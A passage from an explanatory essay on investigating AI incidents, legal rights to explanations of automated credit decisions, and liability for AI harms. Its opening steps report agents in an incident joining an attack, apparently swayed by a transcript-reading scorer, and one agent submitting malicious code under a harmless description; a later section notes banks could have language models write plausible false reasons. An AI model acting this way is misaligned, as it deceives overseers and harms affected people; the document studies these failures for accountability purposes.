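1. **Preserve.** Copy the storage before anyone restarts, repairs or questions the system, and hash the copy. This can conflict with stopping an attack that is still under way. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled the message board and kept copies of the files from the outside storage account, which met both needs. Earlier that month, OpenAI had moved to a fresh version of the software store, and by its account this erased the messages on an earlier board. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the change.

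2. **Collect outside records.** Start with the ones that will expire soonest, and ask for specific items, such as server names, accounts and times. "Were we affected?" is too vague a question to have revealed that OpenAI was the source. Two companies can compare long random credentials by exchanging their hashes, so that neither has to reveal a working password.

3. **Reconcile.** Compare the records in both directions and list every entry that has no counterpart. The clocks may disagree, so find an event that both sides logged and correct for the difference first. The unmatched entries show where to look next, as the untraced messages did when they revealed that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was too small.

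4. **Replay.** Nobody can realistically rerun 1,200 agents that were reacting to one another, but an investigator can rerun a single decision in isolation, with simulated tools. For example, she could restore an agent's transcript up to the moment it joined the attack, remove every statement that the scorer reads transcripts, and count how often the model still joins. This would test the proposed motive far more directly than labelling chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so preserving the weights is not enough unless the investigator can also use them.

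5. **Read the stated reasons.** By this stage, the investigator knows which actions took place and can check the agent's account against them. Reading the account first can distort everything that follows. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

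## The reasons an organisation must give

Unlike an investigator, who can copy disks and rerun models, an applicant who is refused a loan has only the bank's letter. The law determines what that letter must tell them. The EU, the UK and the US all give applicants a right to some explanation, but differ on whether the applicant has to ask for it, how much detail it contains, and whether anyone can check that it is true.

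### When EU law gives a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the organisation must normally provide within a month.

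Because of the word "solely", the bank can have an officer confirm every refusal, then argue that a person decided and that it owes no explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

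The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. If they fell only on the lender, it would owe an explanation that only the agency could give. The Court did not rule SCHUFA's scoring unlawful, and sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed it.

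In the loan case, the bank runs the model itself, so the ruling probably doesn't apply to the provider, which never handles the woman's data. It would apply to the credit bureau if the bank relied heavily on the bureau's score. How it applies to the bank's own officer is less clear, because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies. But an officer who nearly always follows the score is in much the same position as OQ's lender. The bank's review log could count against the bank if the confirmations are only seconds apart.

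### What the explanation must contain

The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the company had already said enough.

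CK challenged the city, and a Vienna court asked an expert what she needed. His minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court feared that, without a way to verify the information, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

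The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because the purpose is to let her contest the decision and most people can't do that with an algorithm. The company must give this explanation however complex the processing is, even if the model is a black box.

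The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the score Dun & Bradstreet had reported to her differed from the one it had used, the company also had to explain the difference.

A company can't refuse access outright because of a trade secret. It must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that a member state can't settle the balance in advance.

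The judgment doesn't give CK the comparison list. The explanation has to be true, but she can test it only by accessing her personal data or complaining to an authority, which can demand whatever information it needs. The dispute was over a phone contract, and she had waited more than five years since winning in Austria.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A bank whose officers take part in refusals may owe an explanation under the AI Act instead. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand from the bank, not the system's provider, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's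 role and the main elements of the decision.

The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and other EU or national law can restrict it. It also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so an applicant who can use the GDPR must do so. For loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may also take precedence. From 20 November 2026, it lets consumers ask for an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if the assessment is only partly automated.

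Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments left the AI Act's general starting date unchanged, as FPF notes, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists no separate date for this right. But the right depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category don't apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, so an applicant probably could not enforce it before then.

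Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale by that date. A bank that buys a credit model in 2029 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 if the provider first sold the same design in 2026. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

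These amendments do not change the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025. Its draft would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. A bank could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The draft does not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h), but it would let organisations refuse access requests that they consider abusive because they were made for purposes other than protecting personal data. A bank might try to use this ground against an applicant who is collecting evidence for a lawsuit. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, possibly in a different form, so a bank should check the proposal's status before drafting its notices.

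### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A bank may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

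In return, the bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and in judging this the bank must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rules by having an officer confirm every automated decision.

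The new articles do not say that the information must include reasons. The UK's right of access still covers the logic of such decisions. However, both CJEU rulings came after Brexit, so British courts can consider them but do not have to follow them, and a British applicant may have to argue again for what CK won.

### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine decides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

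Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

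The commentary also lets the lender choose how to pick the reasons, and describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or those on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose her income score is 25 points below the first average and 10 below the second, while her postcode score is 15 below the first and 17 below the second. Income is the top reason under the first method, and postcode is under the second. A notice with room for four reasons would include both, but if the model has twenty inputs, the choice of method can decide whether the postcode appears.

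The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender's duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies however complex its algorithm, and that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving them. The CFPB also warned that explanation software only approximates a model, and that a lender relying on it must be able to validate the approximation.

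Circular 2023-03 addressed the sample forms that many lenders copy. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender can't tick "insufficient income" just because it is the closest option on the form.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault suggests that the Bureau wanted to withdraw even lawful guidance unless it reduced compliance burdens, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the Bureau thought the circulars had misread the law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, but lenders that use opaque models can no longer assume that the Bureau will enforce this requirement as the circulars described.

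### Teachers who could not check their scores

People may be able to read a reason but not check it, and that problem was central to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and used the scores to help decide whose contracts to end. SAS, the company behind EVAAS, treated the calculations as a trade secret, and the district did not verify them.

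The teachers argued that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something they are entitled to. In May 2017, a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district had admitted that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the method was irrational.

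The district settled that October, before a final judgment, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The ruling also binds only public bodies, because private banks don't owe anyone constitutional due process.

The CJEU rejected the bare formula because CK couldn't understand it, but the Houston teachers wanted enough of the calculation for an expert to repeat it, which would have been far less readable. The Houston judge also handled the trade secret differently from the CJEU, letting SAS keep it but accepting that the district might then have to stop using the scores.

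### One refusal and two notices

Suppose the bank refuses the woman on 10 January with no real human involvement. In the EU, she asks for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and the bank replies along these lines:

> A computer model decided your application. We refuse applications that score below 0.50, and yours scored 0.37. The model used your income (23,000 a year), your debts, your postcode, your time at your address and your repayment record from the credit bureau. In cases like yours, a higher income raises the score and more debt lowers it. If your income had been 27,000 or more, with everything else unchanged, we would have accepted your application. You can contest the result, send us your comments and ask a member of our staff to review the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

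In the US, she wouldn't have to ask for a decision, and many lenders include the reasons in the first letter:

> We are unable to approve your application of January 10. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
> - Excessive obligations in relation to income

The American letter would also contain a standard paragraph about discrimination. Because the bank used a credit report, it would name the bureau, give any credit score it had used, and tell her that she could get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

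### Whether the notices would expose a wrong reason

Suppose the woman earns 32,000, and the program that prepares the model's input swapped the digits. This would explain why the officer thought the figure looked wrong. From the European notice, she can see that the bank used the wrong figure and that her true income is well above the 27,000 she needed. The American notice gives insufficient income as the only reason. She would probably conclude that the bank wanted richer customers, because nothing in the letter suggests that it used the wrong number.

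Suppose that 23,000 is correct, but that half the other postcodes in the bank's lending area would also have brought her score above 0.50. Every sentence in the European notice is still true. The notice lists her postcode among the data, so she knows the model used it, but the notice reports only the change the bank chose to mention. She should write back and ask whether a different postcode would have changed the result. If the bank won't answer, she can complain that it has not explained the principles it actually applied.

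The American notice may be unlawful in this case because it omits a factor that was arguably a principal reason for the decision. She can't tell this from the letter, and the bank can defend itself by citing a comparison group against which her postcode ranks fifth. The bank also has a motive to choose that group, because naming her postcode would give a lawyer a starting point for a discrimination claim.

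If the bank invented the reason, or had a language model write a plausible letter from her file, neither notice would reveal this. CK had a hint only because the company's account contradicted the refusal, but most false explanations will be consistent with the decision they explain.

The European notice is easier for an outsider to test, because it contains a precise prediction. An auditor with the recorded input and the archived model can change the income to 27,000 and see whether the score reaches 0.50. To test the American notice, she also needs to know which method and comparison group the bank used. The bank should record both with the decision, even though the notice doesn't have to mention them.

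### Usable reasons or plausible text

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that an explanation lets people detect errors and discrimination, and decide whether a complaint is worthwhile. It also expects companies to drop unfair criteria rather than disclose them. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If they think they owe no explanation, it wants them to say why within a short deadline. A consumer who suspects a breach could then take the explanation to the authority that enforces the AI Act.

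BEUC reads the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as a guide to Article 86 as well, since both laws are meant to make other rights effective. That seems reasonable, although Article 86 covers only the "main elements" of a decision and courts need not interpret it as broadly. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes Article 86 but predicts it will have limited practical impact, because it applies only to certain high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR.

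A more basic problem is that the explanations may be false. A bank can choose among feature attributions that give different main reasons for the same decision, and a language model can write a convincing reason that had no effect on the decision. A legal duty to give reasons creates demand for such text, and a busy compliance department may not check carefully how it was produced. Even BEUC warns that, without clear guidelines, the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

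Both sides seem right about different errors. The right to an explanation works well when the bank has made a mistake the applicant can recognise, such as a wrong figure for her income, and it probably deters some banks from using criteria they would be embarrassed to list. It works badly when the disputed fact is inside the model, because she has nothing to check the letter against. Better wording won't fix that; somebody with access to the model has to test the reasons in the letter. In Houston, the dismissals based on EVAAS stopped because nobody outside SAS could do this.

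EU law already allows such tests, since data protection authorities can demand the necessary information from a company even if it is secret. An authority could draw 100 of a bank's explanation letters at random each year and rerun the model to check each stated "if". If 5% of the letters were false, the authority would almost certainly find at least one. To catch letters that are true but leave out the postcode, it would also have to rerun each file with other postcodes.

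## Who is held liable

An authority that tests the bank's letters may find that the bank gave the woman a false reason, but that finding doesn't settle who must compensate her. The bank and the provider each deny responsibility, and a court may have to decide between them even when nobody can explain why the model gave her 0.37.

### No one to blame, or the wrong person

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible in such cases. The traditional view is that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that they cannot, even in principle, predict how a learning machine will behave, so we can't hold them morally responsible or liable for its behavior. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility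 can't resolve.

Matthias's argument depends on whether a system's behaviour can be predicted, not on whether it can be explained. The bank can't explain a score of 0.37, but it can run the model on 10,000 past applications and estimate how often the model refuses people who went on to repay. An employer likewise can't predict which of its drivers will crash, but the law makes it pay for accidents they carelessly cause at work. So being unable to predict a single case doesn't rule out liability. It doesn't always rule out blame either, because someone who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable can be at fault for releasing it. Matthias's argument is strongest when a system causes a kind of harm that no reasonable test would have suggested. In that case perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the law can still decide who pays.

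The opposite worry is that blame lands on a person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone is a human who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it.

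The bank's credit officer could end up in this position. Her name is on every confirmation in the review log, so the bank can easily blame her for a refusal she had ten seconds to check.

One reply is that operators usually have some control, and that they might pay less attention if they had no responsibility. The famous accidents Elish discusses also can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Courts can divide fault, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a distracted driver's crash. An operator who wants a fair division needs a record of what the screen showed her and how long she had to act.

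### Blaming the chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame the software came from Air Canada, in a dispute over a bereavement fare. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that they could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the chatbot linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

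In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (Some press reports attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's.) The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

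To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and an employee had already admitted that it used "misleading words". The airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal still found a lack of reasonable care, without relying on the cause of the chatbot's answer, because the airline couldn't say why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

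The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02. The decision includes the calculation, so anyone can check it. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the two fares of C$794.98 and C$845.38 add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars, calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. It was also an easy case, because the company misinformed its own customer on its own website. It is a less useful guide to who is liable when an agent deletes a stranger's files.

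### California's ban on the defence

California has put a similar answer into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, with effect from January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still offer:

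- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability
- evidence that another person or company was also at fault

The legislature acted pre-emptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cites *Moffatt* as an attempt. The analysis also stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text largely answers that objection by listing the defences it permits.

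The list also allows Matthias's argument. A company can't argue in a Californian court that its model acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle with foreseeability when systems behave unpredictably. The outcome will probably depend on which tests the company could have run before it released the model. If testing the model on a few hundred paired applications would have shown that it penalised certain postcodes, the company will find it hard to call the effect unforeseeable.

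No published decision applying the section is yet known. One might come from the lawsuits over ChatGPT, which allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A narrower Connecticut rule prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

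### Whether the vendor answers for its customers' decisions

These rules stop a company from blaming its software, but the bank and the provider can still blame each other. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test case on whether a vendor is liable for decisions its customers make with its tool. Workday sells personnel software that employers can use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no human had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

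Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Workday answers that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' "agent". Under that theory, an employer that hands over the job of rejecting candidates also hands over some of the liability. But the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible enough to proceed. The same is true of her June 2026 ruling, which let most of the claims under Californian law go ahead. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes it as not a final ruling on the merits.

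The parties now dispute who may sue together. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to dissolve that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further classes, which could include millions of people. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She hasn't ruled on the plaintiffs' request, although some coverage, such as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, gives the impression that she has already approved a class action.

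Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. It points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

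This denies that the event happened, and one logged field per application would show whether it did. The filings don't show whether such a log exists. Applicants can't create one, and may not know that there is anything to record. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts think such lawsuits may be rare because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. If Workday gets the age group dissolved, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains, but few people could afford an expert to investigate a single rejection.

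The claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anybody intended it. They don't require anyone to explain why the software ranked one applicant low. The plaintiffs prove disparate impact mainly with statistics, which require records of who belongs to the protected group. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages.

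The agent theory would be harder to apply to the provider in the loan case. Workday hosts the screening tools for its customers, whereas the provider delivered a file of weights that the bank runs on its own servers with its own cut-off.

### Who loses when the explanation is missing

A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. The replays of the woman's application show that the chance that the postcode caused her refusal is between 44% and 100%, so the outcome could depend entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

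Courts can shift that burden by ordering a party to hand over its records or by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party kept evidence back because it would have hurt that party's case. Air Canada denied all of Moffatt's allegations but never said what the bereavement fare was. The tribunal therefore accepted the C$380 that Moffatt remembered hearing on the telephone. The inference works best for facts that a party plainly has, such as its own prices. It is harder to draw against a bank that has disclosed the model's weights and the full input and truthfully says that it can't interpret them.

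EU discrimination law has an older answer to that problem. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that women couldn't tell how their pay was set. The Court held that if they could show that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. An opaque credit model is closely comparable, though a court would have to extend the reasoning from pay to loans. An applicant would also need figures about other applicants, which the bank holds.

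### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 changes the EU's rules of proof for physical injuries. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products.

The directive defines software as a product, which the old law left in doubt. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

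The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has several kinds of help:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
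- **Presumption of defect.** The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Presumption of causation.** If she has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume the link.
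- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one matters most for opaque models. The directive's recitals mention machine learning, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult.

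The woman who was refused a loan can't bring a claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't create a claim.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved certain kinds of fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and has since withdrawn it. She therefore depends on national law and the rules against discrimination.

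Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely directly on the new presumptions against a manufacturer, because an EU directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. Judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A claimant's lawyer should check whether the national act is in force and when the company placed the software on the market.

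### One missed cancer under three sets of rules

Suppose a clinic in the EU uses software that examines photographs of moles. The software rates a patient's mole as low risk, and the clinic sends her home. Eleven months later, a surgeon finds a melanoma that has spread. The clinic is the deployer, and the software company is the provider.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Patient against the clinic or provider, in negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, an injury, and that the failure caused it |
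| Patient against the provider, under the directive | A defect, an injury, and that the defect caused it |
| Clinic against the provider, in contract | A promise in the contract, a breach of it, and a resulting loss |

In all three, somebody also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved the outcome, which is a question for doctors.

The cause of the model's rating matters most in negligence claims. If the patient proves that the provider never tested its software on badly lit photographs, she must also show that bad lighting caused the low rating, because otherwise the carelessness made no difference to her. An expert could photograph a similar mole in good and bad light and compare the ratings, or adjust the brightness of the original image and run the model again. If the clinic had no reason to doubt the software and followed the instructions for using it, the patient may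 be unable to prove that the clinic was careless.

Under the directive, she doesn't have to explain the software's error at first. One missed melanoma doesn't prove a defect, since no test finds every cancer. But if the instructions state that the software misses 5% of melanomas and the disclosed records show that it misses 15%, she has good evidence that it is less safe than people were entitled to expect. The provider may then want an explanation more than she does, because it may lose if it can't explain the rating. To rebut a presumption, for example, it might try to prove that the clinic's broken camera caused the error. The directive therefore puts much of the burden of opacity on the company that built the model. The company still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it.

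An American patient would face more uncertainty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court let design defect claims over a chatbot proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot was a "product". The parties then settled, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*. According to the National Law Review, traditional defect analysis requires a specific account of why a product behaved as it did, which often nobody has for generative AI.

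In contract, the parties decide how much the reason matters. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies that use other firms' AI to review their warranties, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) and caps on liability. Suppose the clinic has to pay the patient €150,000, and the provider has promised to indemnify it but only up to the annual fee of €20,000. The clinic then bears €130,000, even if the model alone caused the error. The provider can't use such a cap against the patient, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit an injured person's rights.

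Contracts also tend to exclude errors that the customer caused. If the clinic had raised the score at which it refers patients to a specialist, the provider would blame the new cut-off, as the loan model's provider does. The log would show whether the new cut-off caused the error if it held the score and both cut-offs. For errors that nobody can explain, the contract should specify who pays. Otherwise the loss will probably stay with the clinic, because it would have to prove a breach.

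### The case for strict liability

A simpler rule, strict liability in its fullest form, would make the provider or deployer pay for every harm its AI causes, even if the product was not defective and nobody was careless. The patient would no longer have to investigate why the model made its decision or how the provider tested it. The cost would fall on companies that can improve the model, insure against its errors and include the expense in their prices.

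The usual objections are that this would be expensive and would deter people from using helpful systems. Invented figures show when the second objection is a good one. Suppose that doctors miss 100 out of 1,000 melanomas, 20 of them through carelessness, while software misses 50. Each miss costs the patient €100,000.

If doctors pay only for careless misses and the software company pays for every miss, the doctors owe €2 million and the company owes €5 million. If they otherwise cost the same, the clinic would save money by using doctors, but 50 more patients would go home with an undetected cancer.

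The figures weaken the objection about cost. When doctors do the work, the misses cost €10 million in total, and patients bear €8 million of that because negligence law doesn't make the clinic pay it. The incentive to avoid the software comes from applying a strict rule to the software and a lenient one to doctors. Applying the strict rule to both would remove the incentive, but that would be a much larger reform, and doctors would certainly object. The directive compromises by requiring a defect, so a provider whose software performs as well as people are entitled to expect doesn't pay for every miss.

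Strict liability seems reasonable for physical injuries from AI, where everybody can agree afterwards that something went wrong. It is less suitable for the refused loan. A bank has to refuse some people, and it shouldn't have to pay for a refusal unless the reason was unlawful, so the parties would still dispute whether the reason was income or postcode. A better rule for such decisions would follow *Danfoss* and require the bank to prove that the refusal was lawful if paired tests show that the model treats some postcodes worse, or if the bank hasn't kept the records needed for such tests.
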